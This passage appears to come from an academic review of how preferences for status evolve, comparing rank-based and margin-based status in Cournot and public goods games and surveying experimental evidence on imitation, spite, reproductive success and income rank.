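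where the best and worst cases are the payoffs that the most and least helpful actions of the others would bring. This is a simple form of rank-dependent weighting, in which only the extreme outcomes gain weight. The number α measures optimism, and δ measures how far players disregard their own beliefs about the others. Schipper calls δ = 1 complete ignorance. Such a player acts in the same way whatever the others do.

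Schipper uses whole-population play, so a preference is stable if no mutant ends up ahead of the residents. Complete ignorance combined with optimism is stable in games of strategic substitutes, while the stable preference in games of strategic complements is complete ignorance with extreme pessimism. The results cover games where each player's payoff depends on their own action and some total of everyone's actions, with a few further conditions. In both kinds of game, the stable players act competitively, as Vega-Redondo's imitators do, choosing what would be best if they couldn't affect the total.

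In the output game, a completely optimistic firm acts as though its rival will produce nothing. It therefore produces 1/2, as does a firm that cares only about the difference in profits. A realist that replaces one of two firms of either type earns more than the firm it replaced did, but less than the one that remains.

Extreme optimism is not always stable. In a market of three extremely optimistic firms, each would produce 1/2, more than the competitive output of 1/3, and a firm that produced less could get ahead. If each firm thinks the other two together might produce anything between 0 and 1, the stable weight on the best case is 2/3. In one of Schipper's own examples, with a different formula for the price, it is about 0.95. Some preferences without complete ignorance are also stable in that example, so Schipper's theorem identifies one preference that survives but doesn't exclude others.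 Types that behave the same way can replace one another by chance, and Schipper notes that this makes the result closer to neutral stability.

Pessimism succeeds in one of Schipper's public goods games. Each of two people contributes between 0 and 1, and each earns a quarter of the square of the total minus half of their own contribution. If both contribute 1, they get 1/2 each, and if neither contributes, they get nothing. A pessimist expects the other person to contribute nothing, and contributing alone brings a loss, so the pessimist contributes nothing. If the other person contributes 1, the pessimist gets 1/4 and the contributor loses 1/4. Two pessimists get nothing, but neither can get ahead of the other by becoming more hopeful.

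Unlike the commitment argument, this one doesn't require players to see one another's preferences, because completely ignorant players wouldn't respond to them. But it does require everyone to play together. In a large population that meets in random pairs, selection removes a hidden optimist among selfish firms, just as it removes a hidden status-seeker. In the public goods game, a rare pessimist among contributors would get 1/4, while the contributors would get 1/2 from one another.

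Optimism and pessimism also can't imitate a concern for relative payoffs in every game. Schipper gives an example where each person earns the square of the total contribution minus a small fraction of their own. Contributing the maximum is best whatever the other person does, so optimists and pessimists both do it. If the fraction is 0.1 and contributions range from 0.1 to 1, two full contributors get 3.9 each. If one of them cuts their contribution to 0.1, they get only 1.2, but the other gets 1.1. In a population of two, that small lead is enough for the slacker to displace the contributor. Someone who cared only about being ahead would choose to slack here, but no belief about the other person would lead an optimist or pessimist to do so.

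## Whether results about payoff margins hold for rank

Most theorems about status-seeking concern players who care how far ahead they are, whereas a player with a rank preference cares only who is ahead. In *Negatively Interdependent Preferences*, Ok and Koçkesen (2001) assume that people want a better position than their peers, and they need further postulates to derive a utility that depends on relative income. Wanting a better position therefore doesn't by itself imply caring about margins. The calculations below, mostly in the output game, illustrate where the two preferences lead to the same behaviour and where they don't, but they prove nothing about other games.

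### Two players who want to win

Suppose two firms care only about finishing ahead. An output of 1/2 gives a firm the largest lead whatever its rival does, so a firm that produces any other amount finishes behind one that produces 1/2. Both firms therefore produce 1/2, just as they would if they maximised their lead.

The two preferences agree here because Schaffer's saddle-point result depends only on the order of payoffs. Duersch and colleagues test whether any opponent can get ahead, not by how much. The result for the competitive output when N firms share one market also depends only on that order.

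If no action is unbeatable, margins matter even between two players. Suppose rock beats scissors by 10, while paper beats rock and scissors beats paper by 1. Players who want only to win choose each action a third of the time, but players who maximise their expected lead choose paper ten times out of twelve, and rock and scissors once each, because scissors loses to rock by so much.

### A bonus for winning

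Most people who like to win presumably care about their own payoff too. Let a firm's utility be its profit plus a bonus b for finishing ahead, with half the bonus for a tie. If it meets a selfish firm that produces 1/3, it wins by producing slightly more. Producing 0.001 more lowers its profit by a millionth, while a firm that maximises the gap between its profit and its rival's produces 1/2, which lowers its profit by 1/36.

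In a large population with hidden types, the bonus becomes costly only because its holders also want to beat one another. Suppose they make up a small share ε of all firms. If they all overproduced by the same amount, each would want to produce slightly more, so they spread out instead. A firm that exceeds the selfish output by d loses d² in profit. At equilibrium, this equals the value of the extra wins it brings:

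ε · b · F(d) = d²

where F(d) is the share of bonus-holders that overproduce by less than d. The average loss works out at εb/2, which shrinks as the type becomes rarer.

When the bonus is 0.1, almost as much as a selfish firm's profit, and fitness depends only on profit, bonus-holders take about 220 generations to fall from 1 per cent of the population to 0.5 per cent, and about 440 more to halve again. The share of gap-maximisers halves in two or three generations, however rare they are. Selection still works against the wish to win, but it hardly affects bonus-holders, who are content with any lead, when they are rare.

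The theorem that selfishness resists every hidden type that acts differently doesn't strictly cover this case, because it assumes that utility changes continuously with actions, and the bonus makes utility jump. This isn't a problem when there are finitely many possible outputs, because even the smallest departure from a strict equilibrium then lowers the payoff by at least some fixed amount.

The jump also causes a problem when two bonus-holders meet and recognise each other. If both produce the same amount below 1/2, either can win the whole bonus by producing slightly more. If both produce 1/2, neither makes a profit and each gets only half the bonus. Either could instead produce 1/4 and earn 1/16, which is more than half the bonus if b is below 1/8. In that case, no pair of fixed outputs is an equilibrium, and the firms would have to randomise.

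### When nobody can be sure who won

In practice people often misjudge who is ahead, especially when the result is close. Suppose that random errors affect the comparison of the two profits, and let f be the probability density of the error at zero. When the firms are level, a small increase in one firm's lead raises its chance of winning by f times that increase. The increase is worth

k = b · f

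per unit. The firm therefore values a unit of its own profit at 1 + k and a unit taken from its rival at k. Dividing by 1 + k gives the same choices as a status weight of

θ = k / (1 + k)

Two such firms produce (1 + k)/(3 + 2k) each. The table assumes normally distributed errors and a bonus of 0.01.

| Standard deviation of the error | k | Equivalent status weight θ | Output of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
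| 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.338 |
| 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.342 |
| 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.353 |
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.368 |

More accurate comparisons make the same bonus act like a stronger concern with margins, because a small lead is more likely to decide the result. But the formula fails if the comparison is too accurate. With an error of 0.005, the formula gives an output of 0.391. A firm could then gain 0.0075 in profit by switching to its selfish best reply, and would lose at most 0.005 in expected bonus.

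This links rank to the results for small populations. When N firms meet in random pairs, the stable status weight is 1/(N − 1), which corresponds to k = 1/(N − 2). In a population of eleven firms, a bonus of 0.01 leads to the stable output if the error is about 0.036.

The equivalence holds only near a tie, because a firm that is clearly ahead gains little by extending its lead. When the error is 0.01, a bonus-holder facing a selfish firm produces about 0.033 more than 1/3, while a firm with the equivalent status weight would produce 0.048 more. The bonus-holder therefore loses about 1 per cent of its profit, not the 2 per cent given by the θ²/36 formula.

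### Winning as a commitment

If rivals can see a firm's preferences, being content with any lead becomes a weakness. A gap-maximiser produces 1/2 even after its selfish rival has cut back to 1/4. A bonus-holder in that position could reduce its output, earn more and still stay ahead. The rival foresees this, so it doesn't cut back as far. If firms can choose only multiples of 0.001, the bonus-holder produces 0.334 and its rival 0.333. The bonus-holder earns 0.1112, hardly more than the 0.1111 that selfish firms earn, while a gap-maximiser would earn 0.125.

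In Heifetz and colleagues' work, a slight bias is advantageous because of how opponents respond to it, but here that response is negligible. Errors in the comparison restore the advantage. A small visible bonus then raises its holder's fitness by about k/27, as a small status weight would.

A firm that cares only about winning has no reason to cut back or to choose a profitable output. Against a selfish rival, it can settle on any output between 1/3 and 1. It earns more than 1/9 if its output is below 2/3 and less if it is above, so its commitment may help or harm it.

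Koçkesen and colleagues state their theorems for players who care about relative payoffs, but their copying argument for two-player games with strategic complements also applies to a player who values both profit and rank. At any equilibrium in which the two players' actions differ, that player must earn more profit than a selfish opponent. The argument doesn't guarantee that an equilibrium exists.

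### Ordinal status games

Economists call status ordinal if it depends only on rank and cardinal if it depends on distances. The results of ordinal models depend heavily on how they treat ties. In *Equilibrium Social Hierarchies*, Haagsma and van Mouche analyse a game in which a player's payoff depends on their own action and on its rank among everyone's actions. In their formula, rank is the number of players with the same or a lower action, so players who tie for the top all get the highest status. They find that players choose the same action if status matters enough compared with their other concerns, and that status-seeking need not be inefficient.

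With this rule for ties, a bonus-holder that meets a selfish firm has no reason to overproduce, because matching the rival's 1/3 already brings the full bonus. It behaves exactly as a selfish firm does, so selection can't remove it. But two bonus-holders could also stay at a higher output, because either would lose its status by cutting back alone. With a bonus of 0.01, any common output from 1/3 to 0.4 is an equilibrium. At 0.4 they earn 0.08 each, and a selfish newcomer would earn 0.09. Whether the preference can survive therefore depends on which equilibrium its holders reach.

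Haagsma and van Mouche had no general proof that an equilibrium exists with more than two players. Kukushkin (2018), in *Equilibria in ordinal status games*, shows that with three players there may be none. In his example, three people choose numbers from 0 to 4, and the first always chooses 4. The other two have these payoffs:

| Choice and position | Second person's payoff | Third person's payoff |
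|---|---|---|
| Preferred number, in the middle position | 11 (choosing 2) | 14 (choosing 3) |
| 4, tied for the top | 9 | 5 |
| Preferred number, in last place | 7 (choosing 2) | 11 (choosing 1) |

If the third person chooses 3, the second would be last at 2, so they jump to 4. The third is then last and drops to 1. The second can now return to 2 without being last. When they do, the third goes back to 3 and the cycle repeats.

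Kukushkin proves that an equilibrium always exists if there are only two status levels, and that players who keep switching to their best replies eventually reach one. With three levels, the proof needs a further assumption. Existence and convergence matter for selection because the usual models compare the fitness of types at equilibrium. If players never settle, a theory of preference evolution needs an account of what they do instead.

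### Keeping up with whom?

In larger groups, people who care about rank and people who care about payoff gaps may also harm different rivals. Suppose three firms earn 5, 9 and 20, and the poorest can spend 1 to reduce either the leader's profit by 8 or the middle firm's by 6. An owner who cares mainly about the gap with the rivals' average profit would attack the leader, which narrows that gap more but leaves the attacker in last place. An owner who cares mainly about rank would attack the middle firm and move up to second, with 4 against 3.

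Spending on visible goods differs in a similar way. Hopkins and Kornienko (2004), in *Running to Keep in the Same Place*, define status as a person's rank in the consumption of such a good and find that everyone spends inefficiently much on it. As an illustration, let utility be

log(income − visible spending) + rank

where rank runs from 0 to 1. The poorest person can't avoid being last and spends nothing. At higher incomes, spending rises at a rate equal to

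density of people at that income × (income − spending)

because a little extra spending overtakes more people where incomes are crowded together.

Suppose average income is 2. Someone with an income of 2 spends 0.70 on status if incomes are spread evenly between 1.5 and 2.5, and 0.61 if they are spread evenly between 1 and 3. Someone with an income of 1.5 has a utility of 0.41 in the more equal society, where they rank last, and 0.45 in the less equal one. *Running to Keep in the Same Place* also finds that the poor are worse off in a more equal society.

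The formula works upwards from the poorest person, so an increase in the incomes of the richest half wouldn't change what anyone in the poorer half spends. This is where cardinal status differs most. In Hopkins (2021), *Cardinal Sins?*, people compare their visible consumption with that of everyone above and below them:

status = −α · average shortfall − β · average lead

The shortfall is measured only against people who consume more, and the lead only against those who consume less. If α is positive and β negative, people dislike being behind and enjoy being ahead. With these preferences, the middle classes may spend more on visible goods and be worse off when the rich get richer and consume more, even though middle-class incomes haven't changed. Greater inequality can increase spending at most income levels, whereas it generally reduces spending in the ordinal models.

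Other results also depend on whether status is ordinal (based on rank) or cardinal (based on the size of the gaps between people). *Ordinal vs cardinal status* (Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2008) takes one well-known finding from each kind of model and shows that neither holds in the other kind. *Wage inequality, labor income taxes, and the notion of social status* (Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2019) examines whether income taxes can curb wasteful spending on status. It finds that wage inequality and taxes are substitutes when status is ordinal but can be complements when it is cardinal.

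If visible spending lowers fitness, selection against a rank preference will be strongest where many people have similar incomes, while selection against a cardinal concern can also depend on how far ahead the rich are.

### Gambles and outcomes that leave the order unchanged

The preferences also differ when people can take risks. Suppose one person has 9, a rival has 10, and someone offers the first person a bet that wins 2 with probability 0.6 and loses 9 otherwise. On average the bet loses 2.4, so someone who wants to narrow the expected gap refuses it. Someone who cares only about rank accepts, because the bet gives them a 60 per cent chance of getting ahead and they will certainly stay behind without it. If they had 11, they would refuse, since they would already be ahead and losing the bet would put them behind.

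Ray and Robson's prediction that people resume gambling when their consumption converges also depends on status being defined by rank. If status is a person's consumption minus the average, a small gain raises it only slightly, however close people's consumption levels are.

A pure rank preference gives its holder no reason to do well when nothing can change the order. Suppose three foragers have 30, 20 and 5 berries, and each can collect up to 4 more. Nobody can overtake anyone, so people who care only about rank are indifferent to collecting the extra berries. A newcomer who cares about rank first and berries second always collects them. The newcomer has more offspring whenever the residents don't collect them, so a pure rank preference is not stable if stability has to hold in every equilibrium.

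### Which stability claims cover rank

The proofs for rank are fewer and mostly narrower than those for margins.

| Claim | Margins | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Selfishness resists hidden newcomers who act differently in random pairs | Proved for continuous utilities | Proved only for games with finitely many actions |
| When the whole population plays together, an action is stable if no lone deviator can get ahead | Proved | Proved, because the condition concerns only order |
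| In random pairs from a small population, a weight of 1/(N − 1) leads to the stable action | Proved | Only an approximation, when comparisons are noisy |
| Visible status-seekers earn more than their selfish opponents | Proved under conditions on the game | No general theorem, though the argument for two players with complements extends |
| A population whose utility includes rank resists newcomers | Not applicable | Neutral stability proved where consumption rank assigns roles |

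In *Evolution of Risk-Taking Behaviour and Status Preferences in Anti-Coordination Games*, Staab's stable type avoids the foragers' problem because its utility rises with consumption at every rank. The proof also relies on a population so large that ties almost never occur, which removes the jumps that cause trouble between two firms. The result therefore supports a concern for rank alongside consumption in that setting, but not a willingness to give up any amount of consumption to win.

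## Evidence on the conditions that divide the models

The models differ in whether they assume that people compare themselves with rivals, recognise one another's preferences, have more children when they rank high, and value rank for its own sake. Researchers have tested all four assumptions, and know most about how people behave towards rivals and least about whether anyone can recognise a status-seeker.

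### Markets in which people see their rivals' profits

If people copy whoever earns the most, or want to earn more than their rivals, markets should become more competitive when rivals' profits are visible. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1999) tested this in *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly* with groups of four people who each ran a firm in the same market for 40 rounds. The price was 100 minus total output, and each unit cost 1 to produce. Total output would be 79.2 units if each firm cared only about its own profit, and 99 units under perfect competition.

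| What participants knew | Average total output, last 20 rounds |
|---|---|
| Demand, costs and rivals' total output | 82.6 |
| Demand, costs and each rival's output and profit | 91.6 |
| Nothing about the market or their rivals | 93.6 |
| Each rival's output and profit, and that all firms faced the same constant conditions | 96.4 |
| Each rival's output and profit only | 138.9 |

The top two rows are the cleanest comparison because participants in both could work out their most profitable output. Seeing individual rivals' results raised total output by 9 units. Four firms that each maximized their own profit minus θ times their rivals' average profit would produce 82.6 units if θ were about 0.2 and 91.6 if it were about 0.7. But imitation predicts the same rise without any concern for status. High output alone is weak evidence for either explanation, since participants who knew nothing about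 their rivals also produced 93.6 units. Those in the bottom row lost money in most rounds and may not have understood the task. Huck, Normann and Oechssler also found more competition when firms saw their rivals' individual actions and profits instead of averages (*Does information about competitors' actions increase or decrease competition in experimental oligopoly markets?*, 2000).

People can also copy successful strangers who aren't their rivals. *Imitation* (Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler, 2005) used this to separate the effect of seeing successful choices from the effect of seeing rivals. Its 162 participants played 60 rounds in markets of three, with new opponents each round and no information about how choices led to payoffs. Some saw the results of the two people they had just played against, some saw those of people in the same position in other markets, and some saw both. In the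 last 30 rounds, participants averaged 605 points if they saw their rivals, 805 if they saw people in other markets, and 691 if they saw both. Selfish players would earn 900 in equilibrium.

Theories of imitation predict this order, but with larger differences. In simulations where players copied the best performer in four rounds out of five and otherwise chose at random, those who saw their rivals earned only 205. Participants copied the most successful person in 41 per cent of decisions when that person was a rival, and in about 35 per cent when they were not. Someone who only wanted a good strategy had more reason to copy people in their own position than to copy rivals, because participants didn't know at first that every position had the same payoffs. The higher rate for rivals therefore suggests some rivalry on top of imitation.

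Imitation is a less convincing explanation when people understand the market. Arifovic, Diao and Hanaki (2023), in *An individual evolutionary learning model meets Cournot*, gave 117 participants a profit calculator, which they used about three times per round over 100 rounds. In markets of three and four firms, visible profits still made competitive outcomes significantly more common. Participants who could see rivals' profits were also more likely to produce at least 10 units more than their best reply to the previous round. They could easily check what this cost them, so they are unlikely to have overproduced out of ignorance. They may have wanted to avoid falling behind, or to punish rivals for producing too much.

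Visible profits had no such effect in markets of two, though there were only 15 pairs. This fits poorly with theories of relative payoff, because a single rival is the easiest to outdo.

Most of these experiments lasted 100 rounds or fewer. Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2013), in *From Imitation to Collusion*, had 72 people play 1,200 rounds of four seconds each, always showing them their rivals' profits. In markets of two, the selfish output was 3 and the competitive output was 6. Median output fell from 4.5 in the first 50 rounds to 0.3 in the last 400, close to the minimum allowed, where joint profit was highest. In markets of three, it fell from 3.5 to 2.1, below the selfish level of 2.7. Participants began by copying the most profitable rival and later matched their rivals' average output. People who cared only about the difference between their own and their rivals' profits would have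 had no reason to cooperate like this.

Oechssler, Roomets and Roth (2015), in *From Imitation to Collusion*, found the same shift towards collusion in six pairs, but not in six markets of four firms. In the last 400 rounds, the four-firm markets averaged 22.2 units per firm, between the selfish level of 19.8 and the competitive level of 24.8. Large groups find it hard to collude, which explains why output didn't fall below the selfish level but not why it stayed above it.

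Researchers could distinguish imitation from rivalry by telling some participants that their rivals are computer programs. People who copy success would copy a profitable program as readily as a person, but most people who want to beat others would presumably care less about beating a program.

### Prizes for beating one's neighbours

In small populations, and where neighbours compete, selection favours people who harm their rivals. Several experiments have created these conditions by changing who competes for a prize. In *Local competition increases people's willingness to harm others*, participants could spend money to make others lose a larger amount. Cash prizes went either to the top earner in each group or to the top earners in the whole session. People did more harm when the prizes were local, even if they had earned the money they spent. They were also more willing to harm members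 of their own group than outsiders, since their competitors were in their own group.

*Local competition promotes hurtful behaviour towards unknown others* (Cason, Riedl and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a game where strangers could help or hurt one another. People often hurt others out of spite or in retaliation when competition stayed within isolated groups. When it extended across several groups, they mainly hurt free-riders and rewarded those who helped, and cooperation grew. *Local Competition Amplifies the Corrosive Effects of Inequality* reports an experiment with 1,205 participants in which unequal starting positions increased conflict and risk-taking, more so when people competed with those they interacted with.

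These results support the claim that the scale of competition matters, but they don't show that people have inherited a taste for spite, because a selfish person would also harm a neighbour to win a prize. In *Competitiveness and Spiteful Behavior*, players in a market of two could lower their later costs by earning more than their rival in the opening period. They competed fiercely in that period and then went back to selfish output. If people adjust this easily, selection may not need to produce a fixed status weight. It would be evidence of an inherited taste for spite if people from communities with intense local competition went on harming strangers when no prize was at stake.

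### How well strangers read one another

The commitment argument requires rivals to recognise a status-seeker at least some of the time. The closest evidence comes from studies of whether people can predict cooperation. In *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993), Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan let groups of three strangers talk for up to half an hour. Each person then played a prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two and predicted their choices. Of the people expected to cooperate, 81 per cent did. Of those expected to defect, 57 per cent did, compared with a defection rate of about 26 per cent across all choices.

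In *We can see inside*, Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) ran three similar studies and reanalysed all the replications they knew of. They confirmed that people predict better than chance after a brief meeting, even when the other person has a reason to deceive them.

People judge trustworthiness less accurately when they have less contact with the person they are judging. Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven (2012), in *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?*, asked people to watch contestants in a television prisoner's dilemma and estimate how likely each was to cooperate. Their estimates averaged only 7 percentage points higher for cooperators than for defectors. Photographs seem not to help. Jaeger, Oud and colleagues (2022), in *Can people detect the trustworthiness of strangers based on their facial appearance?*, found no relation between the judgements and behaviour in two studies with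 131 and 266 students.

A gap of 7 points would arise if observers recognised a person's type in 7 per cent of cases and otherwise guessed from the average. In the output game, even recognition this rare would let a newcomer with a status weight of up to about 0.09 earn more than selfish firms.

But these studies measure how well people recognise cooperators, who usually have reason to make themselves known. A status-seeker benefits from being recognised by a competitor but may want to hide the preference from a potential friend or business partner. Participants also predicted only a single choice, sometimes after hearing promises about it, which can reveal a plan without revealing a lasting preference.

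A direct test would first measure participants' status weights through private choices about their own and other people's money. The participants would then meet strangers and play the output game with them. The commitment argument predicts that selfish players would produce less when facing someone with a higher status weight, even without being told that person's weight.

### Status and the number of children

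The argument from rank-based reproduction works only if high rank led people to have more children. In *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies*, von Rueden and Jaeggi (2016) combined 288 results from 46 studies. They counted physical strength, hunting ability, wealth and political influence as forms of status. Their measures of reproductive success included the number of surviving children, fertility and the number of wives or other partners.

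The overall correlation between men's status and reproductive success was 0.19, so status accounts for only about 4 per cent of the differences in reproductive success among men. The correlation for other primates was 0.80. The correlation among men didn't differ significantly between foragers, herders and farmers, although many anthropologists regard foraging societies as more equal. High-status men had more children mainly because of higher fertility. Higher status was associated with lower child mortality only in societies where men can have several wives, and that correlation was just −0.08.

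A correlation of this size could still matter for selection. Suppose men have five surviving children on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5. A man whose status is one standard deviation above average would then have about half a child more. If a concern for status raised a man's status by a tenth of a standard deviation, he would have about 1 per cent more children. By comparison, a hidden status weight of 1/10 reduces fitness in the output game by only 0.25 per cent.

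This calculation assumes that status causes the extra children. But good health may help men both gain influence and have more children, and a large family may itself bring a man allies and respect. *Fortunate Families?* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2023) provides better evidence of causation because it uses the randomness of Swedish lotteries. Winning made men more likely to marry and less likely to divorce, and led them to have more children. For women, the only clear effect was a temporary rise in divorce. These results show an effect of wealth itself, although modern Sweden is very different from the societies in which human preferences evolved.

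A lottery prize raises a man's wealth and his rank together, so the Swedish results don't show which one matters. They fit the marriage model, in which people want a rich household and rank is only a means to it. *Evolution of Risk-Taking Behaviour and Status Preferences in Anti-Coordination Games* cites a 2022 study by Bottan and Perez-Truglia as evidence that relative income matters when people choose where to live, particularly for single people. This would make sense if relative income affects whom they can marry.

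The extreme models, where a single winner has all the offspring, fit humans poorly. Ross and colleagues (2023), in *Reproductive inequality in humans and other mammals*, found that the number of surviving offspring varies less among men than among males of most other mammals. Researchers could isolate the effect of rank by following lottery winners' neighbours, who fall in rank while their own wealth stays the same. If rank itself matters, these neighbours should marry later or have fewer children than similar people whose neighbours didn't win.

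### Paying to destroy other people's money

If people care about their relative payoff, some should be willing to pay to make others poorer. Zizzo and Oswald (2001) offered 116 people this choice in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* Participants in groups of four gained unequal sums through betting and arbitrary gifts, and could then anonymously destroy one another's money. About 62 per cent did so, and roughly half of all the money was destroyed. Destroying one unit cost participants between 0.02 and 0.25 units of their own money, and higher prices discouraged them surprisingly little.

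Someone with a status weight of θ will pay for this only if θ is greater than the price, so anyone who paid 0.25 acted as though θ were at least 1/4. Among strangers in the output game, a weight of 1/4 would reduce fitness by 1.6 per cent.

The participants may not have been seeking status, though. They destroyed more of the rich participants' money, and many seemed to care whether those participants deserved it. The final stage of the experiment also allowed them to do almost nothing except destroy money. Other experiments have produced very different rates. In Abbink and Sadrieh's *The pleasure of being nasty* (2009), people destroyed a partner's money almost 40 per cent of the time if they could pass it off as bad luck, but less than 10 per cent if the partner would know. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* reports a rate of about 8 per cent. Only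 56 per cent of those who acted spitefully described their choice accurately afterwards, so some may have been confused.

Kimbrough and Reiss (2012), in *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness*, repeatedly gave people the chance to harm a stranger at no cost and without being noticed. Most behaved consistently, and most did either no harm or as much as they could. The status-weight formula predicts this split, because when harm is free, anyone with a positive θ should do the maximum and anyone with a negative θ should do none. For the same reason, the experiment can't measure how strong anyone's spite is, which matters because selection depends on what people are willing to give up to harm others.

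Experiments on punishment often do not separate rank from money. Paál and Bereczkei (2015), in *Punishment as a Means of Competition*, observed 80 people in a highly competitive public goods game. Players' contributions had no significant effect on how much they were punished. Players punished one another to gain a higher rank and a better financial result, but the two went together, so either could have been the motive. To separate rank from the size of payoff gaps as well, an experiment could let participants pay either to narrow the gap to a distant leader or to overtake the person just ahead.

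### Income rank and satisfaction

Surveys give stronger evidence that rank matters separately from the size of the gaps. Boyce, Brown and Moore (2010), in *Money and Happiness*, used data on about 12,000 British adults to compare each person's income with the incomes of similar people, such as those of the same age or education. A person's rank within this group predicted life satisfaction, while neither absolute income nor the group's average income had any further effect. People also gave more weight to those above them than to those below.

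This pattern fits a preference for rank, but it also fits percentile coding, in which people use local incomes only to judge what counts as a good salary. Satisfaction surveys can't distinguish between these explanations because both predict the same answers.

In *Inequality at Work*, Card, Mas and colleagues (2012) told randomly chosen employees of the University of California about a website that listed everyone's salary. Employees who earned less than the median for their unit and occupation became less satisfied and more likely to look for another job, while those above the median didn't change. Pay rank mattered more than differences in the amount of pay. This is good evidence against the view that people care only about their own income, because the experiment didn't change anyone's pay. But a low-paid employee who sees what colleagues earn also learns that a better salary may be available,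 which is a sensible reason to look for another job.

A neighbour's lottery win gives people no good reason to think their own prospects have improved. Kuhn, Kooreman and colleagues (2011), in *The Effects of Lottery Prizes on Winners and Their Neighbors*, studied a Dutch lottery that gives cash and a new car to participants in a randomly chosen postcode. People who hadn't taken part but lived next door to winners later had significantly more cars than other non-participants. They may have wanted to keep up, or just become more interested in cars.

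An experiment could separate percentile coding from a wish to be ahead by letting participants learn the range of incomes they can expect, then raising other people's incomes. The increase would give participants no new information about their own opportunities, so their satisfaction should stay the same if they use others' incomes only to judge their own, but fall if they mind being overtaken.

### The fear of coming last

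Kuziemko, Buell and colleagues (2014) proposed in *"Last-place Aversion"* that people particularly dislike being at the bottom. In one experiment, participants received different sums at random, saw where they ranked, and chose between a small certain gain and a gamble. People who could escape last place by gambling accepted gambles that those higher up refused. In another experiment, participants had to give money to the person just above or just below them. Those in second-to-last place were the most likely to give it to the richer person, since helping the poorer one would have put them last.

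The choice to give to the richer person suggests that participants cared about rank rather than money, because giving didn't change their own sum. But *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics* (Camerer et al., 2016) repeated the gambling experiment and found no statistically significant effect.

People may also dislike upsetting an existing order, even one they are not part of. In *Rank reversal aversion inhibits redistribution across societies* (2017), Xie and colleagues asked participants to decide on transfers between other people. Participants were less willing to approve a transfer if it would make the poorer person richer than the other. Someone in second-to-last place might therefore refuse to help the person below because they dislike changing the order, rather than because they fear coming last. Researchers could check this by having each participant make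 the same transfer decisions both as a member of the group and as an outsider. If the fear of last place is real, participants should be less willing to help the person in last place when they are second-to-last themselves than when they are outsiders.

### Estimates of spite, altruism and Kantian concern

A person can have several motives for a single choice, so economists also estimate utility functions from many choices by the same people. In *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2019) studied 174 students in Zurich and found three groups. About 40 per cent were strongly altruistic, 50 per cent were moderately altruistic, and the remaining 10 per cent disliked being behind and would pay to reduce the income of someone who had more. Hardly anyone was purely selfish. Most of these students therefore had a negative status weight, whereas selection favours a positive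 one in small populations or among visible rivals in the output game.

In *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, Boris van Leeuwen and Ingela Alger (2024) added the Kantian concern, which is a concern with what would happen if everyone acted alike. Their participants played prisoner's dilemmas, trust games and ultimatum games with varying payoffs. To separate the Kantian concern from a concern for others, van Leeuwen and Alger also took into account what participants expected their opponents to do. One group combined the Kantian concern with a dislike of inequality, and another combined it with spite. Altruism and spite therefore don't fully describe how people depart from selfishness.

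The combination of spite and Kantian concern resembles the preferences that Alger and colleagues derived for islands where neighbours are both relatives and competitors. But people could also have learned this combination from their society's rules about fairness and competition.

The island model predicts that people will be more spiteful where neighbours compete more intensely for land or marriage partners, if relatedness is the same, and less spiteful where war with outsiders is more common. To test this, researchers would need to estimate preferences with the same games in many communities and measure competition, migration and relatedness independently. Comparing migrants with people who stayed would help show how much people learn from the community they live in.
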